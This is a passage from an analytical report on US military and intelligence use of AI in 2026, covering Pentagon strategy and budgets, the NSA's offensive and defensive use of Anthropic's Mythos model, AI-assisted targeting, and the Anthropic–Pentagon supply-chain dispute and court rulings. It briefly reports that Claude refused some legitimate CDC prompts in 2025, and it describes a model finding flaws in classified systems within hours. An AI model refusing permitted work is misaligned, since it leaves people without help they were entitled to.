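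Google later returned to military work. After breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon pointed to Google, OpenAI and SpaceX as alternative suppliers, according to SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*, a 2026 Associated Press report. In both cases, one company's refusal had little effect as long as others were willing to sell, though in 2026 the replacement had to match a leading model already running on classified networks.

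The Third Offset and the 2026 memorandum have much the same goal, but the means have changed. In 2014 the Pentagon was looking for technologies that might give it an advantage in future wars. By 2026 private companies were releasing better general-purpose AI models every few months, and Hegseth's main worry was that his department would be too slow to use them.

### Sorting intelligence

An intelligence service collects much more than its staff can read, watch or translate. AI can search this material, summarise it and mark the parts that a person should see. It can also rewrite a report so that more people are allowed to read it. For example, a top secret report may give the position of a missile launcher along with details that would reveal how a spy or satellite found it. Someone has to take out those details before troops with a lower clearance can use the position.

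Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee in May 2026 that his troops had used AI "bots" in the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence to the lower "secret" level. He said this took seconds and allowed them to share the intelligence with drone operators. Public evidence of military AI use is rarely stronger than this, because he was describing his own command's work to the body that oversees it. As SecurityWeek reports his testimony, he didn't say how often the software left in information it should have removed.

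Over 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models, within five months of its launch, according to a Pentagon statement relayed by Fudan University in Shanghai. That is more than 40% of the staff Hegseth wanted to reach. But they entered only tens of millions of prompts, according to the same statement, an average of roughly 15 to 75 per person. Many of them probably tried the platform a few times and went back to working as before.

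### Finding software flaws

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner didn't intend, such as read private files. An AI model can search large amounts of code and test suspicious passages faster than human experts. Once a flaw is found, a defender repairs it, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. Most of the work before that step is the same for both, so one model can serve both of the NSA's missions.

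The evidence that the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos built up over several months. In April 2026, two unnamed sources told Axios that the agency was using it, even though the NSA belongs to the department that had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk (*Scoop*, 2026). The sources couldn't establish what the NSA was using it for.

In June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the NSA's chief, Joshua Rudd, had told him Anthropic's Mythos model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. This was in a test that Anthropic and intelligence agencies ran together, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026). An unnamed official, who may have known more than Warner, said that Mythos had found certain flaws within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. In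 both accounts, the model quickly found flaws in systems that the government had tried hard to protect, which alone would make the NSA want it for defence.

Several reports agree that the NSA has explored Mythos as an offensive tool, but they don't establish that it has used the model to break into a foreign network. The Financial Times reported that the agency was using Mythos for "offensive cyber operations" with help from about half a dozen Anthropic engineers inside the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The newspaper's sources didn't know whether the engineers took part in any actual operation. In August, officials told the New York Times that the NSA had Mythos on an "experimental" basis and was using it to test American military networks and look for weak points in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian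 ones.

A recently departed official told the Times that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". CIA Director John Ratcliffe said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Both remarks fit the security dilemma. When a government sees how quickly a model finds flaws in its systems, it will expect rivals to use similar models against it and will want to be ready to do the same to them.

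The NSA's access to AI models isn't guaranteed, though. The New York Times reported in June that the agency had lost access to Mythos during the government's dispute with Anthropic. It was using the model again by August. The NSA could have avoided the interruption by owning its model, but it would first have had to build one as good as Mythos.

### Planning and targeting

Project Maven's most important product is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and licenses to the military. It combines data from military sensors, the open internet and data brokers (companies that collect and sell information about people and businesses). AI tools, including language models from companies such as OpenAI, then turn the data into recommendations, some of which are possible targets. In the uses that officials have described, a person still has to decide whether to attack.

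Most of the benefit is speed and the smaller staff it makes possible. A CSET case study cited by SecurityWeek found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery "just as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history" with 2,000 fewer people. The comparison doesn't show whether the targets were the right ones. A smaller staff handling as many targets may also have less time to notice mistakes, unless the software saves more time than the extra work takes.

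The Times described Maven as suggesting targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran, and Toh and Mullins add that it has supported strikes in Iraq and Syria. AI's role in American targeting is therefore well established, but how much difference it makes is much less clear, because the public record doesn't show how many of its suggestions commanders rejected or how often it was wrong.

Senior officers sound more cautious than Hegseth. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said troops "have to be very careful" about using AI in lethal operations. He could imagine AI one day choosing targets, but said people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Asked about his remarks, an anonymous Pentagon official said the department was working on tools to help troops find targets and strike them sooner.

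This difference may come partly from their jobs. Commanders are responsible when a strike kills their own troops or civilians, while Hegseth set up monthly reports on how fast each project moves. Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, thinks the public often underestimates how cautious the US military is about new technology. If she is right, the people who use AI may apply more restraint than the strategy requires. But this restraint depends on who is in command, and the next commander may be less careful.

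### Logistics and autonomous weapons

Armies spend much of their effort on supply and repair. AI can help them predict which aircraft parts will fail and where fuel will run short, and choose routes for convoys. Airlines and delivery companies do similar work, so commercial software should be fairly easy to adapt. These are also the military uses least likely to worry an AI company.

Most of the public evidence is about what officials want from AI. Melissa Johnson, who runs purchasing for Special Operations Command, said AI should reduce "the cognitive workload on mundane tasks", and the command's top enlisted official hoped it would take over administrative work. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $13.5 billion for "contested logistics" (supply under enemy attack) as part of its drone programme.

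An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Many drones are only partly autonomous. They might steer themselves for the last part of a flight, after a person has chosen the target. This is useful in a war like the one in Ukraine, where jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Full autonomy would let one person send out hundreds of drones at once, which is probably why the Pentagon pays so much attention to swarms.

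The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group leads much of this work. It absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, and its staff have been testing systems with companies and giving them immediate feedback (Breaking Defense, 2026). Bradley spoke of AI choosing targets as something for the future. That fits the rest of the public evidence, though the most advanced programmes would be secret.

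Even a determined military may take a long time to get such weapons into use. Steckler (2026), in a study of drones for the Carnegie Endowment, identifies eight bottlenecks. Some are technical or industrial, such as integrating new systems with old ones. Others come from the Pentagon's culture and bureaucracy, and from politics, testing and oversight. Hegseth's board can waive some of the paperwork, but it can't make factories produce more drones or make unreliable software work. Some bottlenecks also exist for good reason, such as tests of whether a drone can tell a tank from a school bus.

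### What the Pentagon asked for

For the 2027 fiscal year, the Trump administration requested about $1.45 trillion for defence. It put $1.1 trillion of this in the regular budget and $350 billion in a separate package. The package was supposed to go through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws with a simple majority. Nearly all the new AI money was in the package. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down the $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy" as follows:

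| Item | Request | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | $53.6 billion | Buying drones ($16.9 billion), defence against enemy drones ($14.4 billion), contested logistics ($13.5 billion), and software and training |
| AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centres and other computing equipment, much of it government-owned |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Secret |
| The seven projects in Hegseth's memorandum | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

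The projects that Hegseth presented as the core of his strategy would get half a percent of this money, on top of their existing funds. Most of the rest would buy equipment, so "AI spending" in defence is largely spending on drones and computers. The projects' small share makes some sense, because they use models that private companies have already paid to develop.

The growth in drone spending is easy to overstate. Breaking Defense calculates that the autonomous warfare group's budget would rise by 24,070%, from $225.9 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion in 2027, including $1 billion from the regular budget. But the group was small and new in 2026, and other parts of the military were already buying drones. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026, the first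 time it had given them their own budget category. The 2027 request is about four times this broader figure.

Analysts don't agree on how much the AI infrastructure would cost either. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also gives $46 billion, for what it describes as a multi-year effort. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $29.5 billion, but it covers research and purchases and leaves out operating costs and classified money, which may explain part of the gap. Secret programmes could make the total for military AI much higher than any public figure, and the intelligence agencies publish almost nothing about their AI spending.

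Congress had not approved the package by late November 2026. President Trump called for it again on November 12 (Rainey, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, 2026), but McDougall, in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (2026), described it as "likely off the table" after the Democrats' gains in that month's elections. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a package of that size was "not going to happen". Senators proposed moving about $69 billion of it into the regular budget, with priority for missile defence, drones and munitions (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026), so the drones are more likely to be funded than the data centres.

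The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, complains that after the January strategy "the budget did not follow". The administration did ask for a great deal of money, so the complaint applies to Congress. The administration may also be partly responsible, because it put AI in a package that depended on one party's votes. Officials said they used the package for one-time increases and for more freedom over when to spend the money. The regular budget would have been a safer place for AI if it was as urgent as the memorandum suggests.

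Congress can also use the budget to demand information. A Senate committee's defence bill would limit the autonomous warfare group's funds, and Hegseth's travel money, until the department delivers reports that earlier laws required. Such conditions are a modest form of civilian control that works even when legislators know little about the technology.

### A small customer

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The department could spend much less than the combined maximum of $800 million. According to Phenomenal World, four American technology companies spent $320 billion in 2025, which is 400 times that maximum.

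The comparison is rough because it sets payments for services against investment in buildings and equipment, and only Google's parent company is in both groups. It also leaves out secret contracts and models that the military gets through suppliers such as Palantir. A cleaner comparison is with Anthropic's own revenue, which the company projected at $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. At that rate it takes in $200 million in less than two days. The contract money was a small part of Anthropic's business, though losing the contract could hurt the company in other ways.

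This is unusual for a technology that the military considers decisive. In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, so the companies built what the government needed.

The Pentagon benefits greatly from being a small customer, because others pay for most of the research. Hegseth's memorandum includes a plan to "leverage the hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into AI. The Pentagon gets models it could hardly afford to develop, for less than the price of a few fighter jets. But as a small customer, it has little say over what the labs build, and it can't make them accept its terms by threatening to take its money elsewhere.

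The government has other kinds of leverage besides its spending. It can forbid its contractors to use a company's products, which threatens the company's sales to many firms as well as to the Pentagon. It also controls export licences, and its approval can reassure other buyers. A state that is weak as a customer therefore has a reason to act more like a regulator or an owner. This would help to explain why the government turned to stronger measures so quickly in 2026, when the sums in dispute were so small.

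Toh and Mullins see the dependence as part of a longer decline in the state's abilities. During the Second World War, government planners set prices and decided which factories got scarce materials. From the late 1970s on, the government increasingly left technology development to private companies and lost many of the people who knew how to build and maintain its systems. Officials expected competition to lower costs, but the defence industry merged into a few dominant firms and costs didn't fall. Toh and Mullins argue that AI repeats the pattern. The military mostly rents its AI, so it has limited ability to examine the models and data behind life-and-death decisions.

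Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise and take control of the data that military AI uses, while still buying commercial products where that works well. They accept that this would be expensive and less efficient at first. Their focus on data seems sensible, because a government is unlikely ever to match the labs at building models, and models are easier to replace than the system around them. By August 2026, Pentagon officials said other models had replaced Claude in nearly all the military systems that had used it, although Toh and Mullins doubt that the replacements are adequate. Nobody has proposed replacing Palantir's Maven platform nearly as quickly, even though taxpayers paid for its development.

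The request for $46 billion points in the same direction, though officials justified it mostly on grounds of efficiency. They called the current practice of buying scattered groups of AI chips "fiscally unsustainable" and wanted government-owned infrastructure instead. The sum is about a seventh of what the four companies spent in 2025, and their spending has grown since, so the Pentagon would become a major buyer of computing power but remain far behind them. The plan includes a "strategic training core", which suggests that the department wants to train or adapt some models itself. Even with its own computers, it would still need labs to supply frontier models unless it developed its own, and a lab could refuse to supply the next one.

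### Growth, jobs and votes

Security is only one of the reasons the US government wants a strong AI industry. The presidential order that Hegseth quoted in his memorandum lists three purposes for American AI dominance, with "economic competitiveness" before national security. The $320 billion that four companies spent in 2025 equaled about 1% of the country's yearly economic output. Some of that money was spent abroad or on imported equipment, so it added less than that to American growth, but a sudden stop in the spending would still hurt any president.

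The Pentagon's budget documents also include economic aims. The largest part of the $350 billion package, $113.1 billion, was for the industries that supply the military, and officials linked it to Trump's "once-in-a-century revival of American industry". That part included money to train workers and bring production back from other countries, as well as $1 billion for a fund that could invest in AI hardware and was supposed to make a return. Some of these programmes would strengthen the military, since a country at war needs factories. They would also create jobs in many congressional districts, which makes them easier to defend politically than a secret software project.

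Business and security interests overlap but are not the same. Phenomenal World describes an alliance between the national security establishment and Silicon Valley that meets at places such as the Hill & Valley Forum, which the Trump donor Jacob Helberg founded in 2023 before he joined the State Department. Many security officials believe the US is in a long struggle with China. Technology executives often use the same language but also want customers abroad, and the administration has made exporting American chips and models one of its goals. When officials talk about "winning the race", they may therefore mean military superiority, market share, or both.

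Trump also made the $350 billion request a test of party loyalty. "Republicans must deliver for our Warriors," he wrote when he renewed it, a few days after an election in which his party had done badly. "The Democrats never will." He may still have meant the appeal sincerely.

But fear of AI has led more than 1,300 AI workers to call on the country to slow development. Some people in the administration responded by asking what China would do. They believe the United States is about six months ahead and are afraid of losing that lead. In May 2026, Trump called off an order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, saying he thought it might "get in the way of that lead". The New York Times points out that too little regulation also carries a political risk, especially if more incidents make the public feel that the technology is out of control.

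## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When Anthropic refused Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause, its models were already running on the military's classified networks, so the Pentagon couldn't simply switch suppliers. The dispute that followed is probably the best documented so far between an AI lab and a state, because two lawsuits made emails, memos and sworn statements public.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main ruling in one of those lawsuits. From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret projects. Toh and Mullins note that Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on classified military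 networks.

Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public. Those terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract. Once a model was running on a classified network, Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, change the model, or switch it off.

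### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He offered more than once to help the department switch to another supplier.

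Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on December 4 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

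Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

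### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither announcement cited any legal authority.

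Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Hegseth had actually designated the company twice, under two laws with similar wording:

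| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| A notable safeguard | The secretary must tell Congress which milder measures he considered | The company gets advance notice and a chance to reply, unless the matter is urgent |
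| Who hears a challenge | Federal trial courts | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25 |

Congress passed the older law because it worried that a global computer industry would let enemies slip harmful code into military systems. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic was the first American company to receive such a designation publicly, according to The Jerusalem Post. The older law covers only computer systems for purposes such as intelligence, command and weapons, and it does not let the secretary forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier.

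### What the Defense Production Act could have done

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. A company that wilfully disobeys an order under the act commits a crime. But the act is mainly about which orders a supplier must fill first, and Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about terms. Commerce Department rules under the act generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms, since they had always applied to military customers. The government could have replied that the rule is about things like price and payment, or tried to change the rule.

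Much would have depended on what Hegseth ordered. The act would have been most useful for getting Anthropic to keep supplying the existing Claude without the two limits, because the company would only have had to give up a contract clause. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain military tasks would have been more doubtful. Anthropic could have called this a new product, and it might have raised the free-speech questions about computer code that the courts left open in Bernstein's encryption case. An order for future models would also have had a practical problem, because the government can't easily force researchers to stay in their jobs or do their best work. General Groves had to make concessions to his physicists for the same reason.

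The judge in California, Rita Lin, thought Hegseth's two threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. They are easier to reconcile than she suggests, since by Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic the military should worry about a supplier that it badly needs and that might cut it off. Michael's email of March 4 is harder to explain, since he had called the company an unacceptable threat two days earlier.

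### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Lin suspended the measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had misused the 2010 law.

She relied mainly on the government's own documents. Michael made the whole case for the designation in a four-page memo he wrote on March 2, after Hegseth had announced the decision. He said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it himself while he was negotiating with the company. The government also conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business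 with Anthropic.

The government's technical argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin replied that the department tests each new version and decides whether to install it, and that other companies' models carry the same risk.

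The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation in a two-to-one vote.

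Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence. He accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon can't rely on old models "trapped in amber". He also rejected the free-speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

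Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, because the word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage. She did not think Congress had meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

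Her reading seems more natural to me than the majority's. Under the majority's reading, almost any software company that updates its product and limits how customers use it could count as a security risk.

The majority's best evidence is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had said "an adversary", presumably to widen the law's scope. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain.

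The two rulings don't formally conflict, since the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but Lin and the majority disagree about the government's motive. Anthropic's refusal of the clause explains why the Pentagon wanted to stop relying on Claude, but not why housing and health officials had to stop using it too, which anger at the company's public statements explains better.

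On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when Morse wrote on November 20, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

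### Should a supplier have a veto?

Americans elect a president and a Congress, not Anthropic, to decide how their military fights. Michael said the military's rules couldn't be "in the hands of one private company". A commander who plans an operation around Claude also needs to know that it will do the job. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The government also cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude had refused some legitimate prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

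But a refusal to sell is a veto only if the buyer has no alternative, and Hegseth told Anthropic he had many. If he was right, the company couldn't stop the military from doing anything; otherwise, banning Claude would have deprived troops of something they needed. The argument would be much stronger if one lab got far ahead of the others, because its terms of use could then become military policy in practice, and voters couldn't remove its managers.

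The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway, WFMD reports. His statement makes the limits look easy to accept, but it also makes Anthropic's insistence on them look unnecessary. The underlying disagreement was about how much the word "lawful" rules out. A promise to stay within the law was weaker protection than it sounded, because government agencies can often buy data about Americans from brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine that data into detailed profiles of millions of people. The main American rule on human judgement in autonomous weapons is also only a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite by itself.

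Anthropic's case rests on a freedom that most companies have. A manufacturer that knows how its product fails can refuse to sell it for a use in which failure would kill people. Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose another vendor, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. The company objected to the accompanying punishment. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about doing business with it, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the punishment would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

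Most of these witnesses had an interest in the outcome, and the government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing. But Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month, so neither side can show how those measures would have affected the company.

Anthropic's argument is also stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Claude's developers know more than most people about whether it can choose targets reliably, which is largely a technical question. But a company has no special authority over how closely a government may watch its citizens, because that is a political question. The freedom to refuse would equally protect a lab whose owner wanted to withhold useful tools from a government he disliked.

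The Pentagon could reasonably refuse to build its systems around a supplier whose terms it rejected, and keep that supplier's models out of its contractors' weapons. But its reasons for doing so can't justify telling a contractor's accountants not to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

### Replacing Claude

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just won business Anthropic had lost. Google also made a deal for classified work that spring. Toh and Mullins say the new agreements appear to give the military more control over how it uses the models. OpenAI's deal came so quickly that the two sides had probably been negotiating before the ban, so it is poor evidence that the punishment frightened other labs into accepting the Pentagon's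 terms.

In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems, or risk losing their Pentagon business. The deadline was September 1, 180 days after the March 5 memo. According to the New York Times report *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), the contractors learned within a month that they could ignore the instruction for now. The Pentagon said in August that other models had largely replaced Claude. That could still be true if the contractors were further behind than the department itself.

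The NSA kept using Mythos through much of the dispute. Its senior officials argued that finding and repairing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without it. The exception suggests that officials were willing to judge the risk case by case, which the D.C. Circuit had excused Hegseth from doing. It doesn't prove that the designation was insincere, since testing a model is less risky than depending on it in battle. After Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports. He was legally correct, because her ruling left the second designation in place.

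The government's power over its contractors made Anthropic's customers nervous within days, long before any court had ruled. Besides its civilian income, Anthropic had Mythos, a model announced in April that parts of the government didn't want to give up, and this probably helped it a good deal. With a weaker model, Anthropic might have won the same court rulings and still lost nearly all its government work.

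Other disputes could easily turn out differently. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" its founders created it for. A lab that cared less about such limits, or that depended on military orders as the rocket companies Leung describes did, might have given in. The war with Iran also made the D.C. Circuit more reluctant to intervene. Labs that give in quietly leave no court record, so the public is more likely to hear about the companies that resist.

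### Rules made by contract

For three months, one Anthropic executive and one Pentagon official negotiated by email over whether the military could use a leading AI model for mass surveillance of Americans. Any agreement would have covered only Anthropic's products, and only while the contract lasted, and another lab could have accepted different terms the next day. The people under surveillance would have had no part in the negotiations and probably no way to enforce the agreement.

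Contracts can sensibly cover details such as how the military tests a new model or how much notice it gets before a supplier withdraws one, but they are a poor way to decide what the state may do to its citizens. Congress could allow or prohibit either use for every supplier at once. That would make the meaning of "all lawful uses" more definite and a company's private limits less important. The courts have ruled on how the government may treat a supplier, but not on whether it may use AI in these ways.

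Congress had a chance to get involved in March. The 2010 law required Hegseth to explain to several committees which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. He sent them six identical letters without that explanation, and Congress didn't ask for more information.

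## Who decides when a model is released: US oversight from 2023 to the end of 2026

Until 2026, AI companies decided for themselves whether to release a model. By the end of that year, the government had forced a leading model off the market for more than two weeks and was asking to see others before release, although Congress hadn't given any agency that job. This issue is separate from the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which was about what one customer could do with a model.

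### Reporting duties and voluntary tests

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). He used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or computer calculations. That was probably more than any model then on the market had needed. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful.

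The order legally required companies only to report, so a company with alarming test results could still release its model. President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. He could end the reporting requirement with his signature alone because Congress had never written it into law.

Voluntary testing continued after the repeal. Biden's administration had set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department agency that once shared responsibility for encryption standards with the NSA. According to EA Crux Project, a wiki, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to their models. Three months later, the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,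 or CAISI, in June 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI reached similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and announced that it had renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Under these agreements CAISI could test a model before release but couldn't stop the release. It had no law of its own and depended on the companies' cooperation. Its influence came mostly from its expertise and its published reports, including those on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

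### Why Mythos changed the debate

Earlier arguments about dangerous AI had mostly concerned future systems, but Mythos was a finished product when Anthropic limited access to it in April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reports. The danger was hacking, which banks and intelligence agencies already understood. Anthropic also chose, largely by itself, which organizations could repair their software first.

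The government wasn't ready for this. According to the think tank IFP, the White House hastily assembled a task force, while the Treasury Department and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and similar systems, still had no access to the model. According to Westword, the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give the model to more organizations, though the objection had no obvious basis in law.

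On his first day in office, Trump promised to free AI from government constraints. By early May 2026, his staff were preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models, in the words of Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). One plan would have put the Pentagon in charge of safety tests for AI used by federal, state and local governments. A source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said work on that plan had started before Mythos came out, so the model probably sped up a change already under way.

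The administration also considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to the Miami Herald. Trump then called off a first version of his order in May.

### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create two things.

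The three agencies first had to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a defence agency now decides which models need special attention. The Commerce Department had only an advisory role, even though its own centre was already testing models for five leading companies.

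They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", so the government would often be the first outsider to use it. The developer and the government can then choose the trusted partners together.

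The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order has no criteria for choosing them. A company that gets a model like Mythos early can fix its software before attackers have anything similar. Without criteria, officials could favour companies they like, and a company they left out would have no published standard to appeal to.

Trump ruled out using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government. If an agency mishandled a model that a developer had shared voluntarily, the developer would have to rely on some other law.

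The tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus wouldn't qualify unless it was also good at breaking into computers. This helps explain why the NSA got such a large role, because it has more experience with hacking than any other American agency.

Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, called the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The firm overlooks the agreements CAISI had signed a month earlier, but it is right that the order created a much more extensive administrative structure for a voluntary scheme.

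A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter released on June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role and praised its expertise, but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish what it could. Researchers and companies outside the government had used CAISI's results, and they can't use classified ones.

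### Eighteen days of export controls on Fable 5

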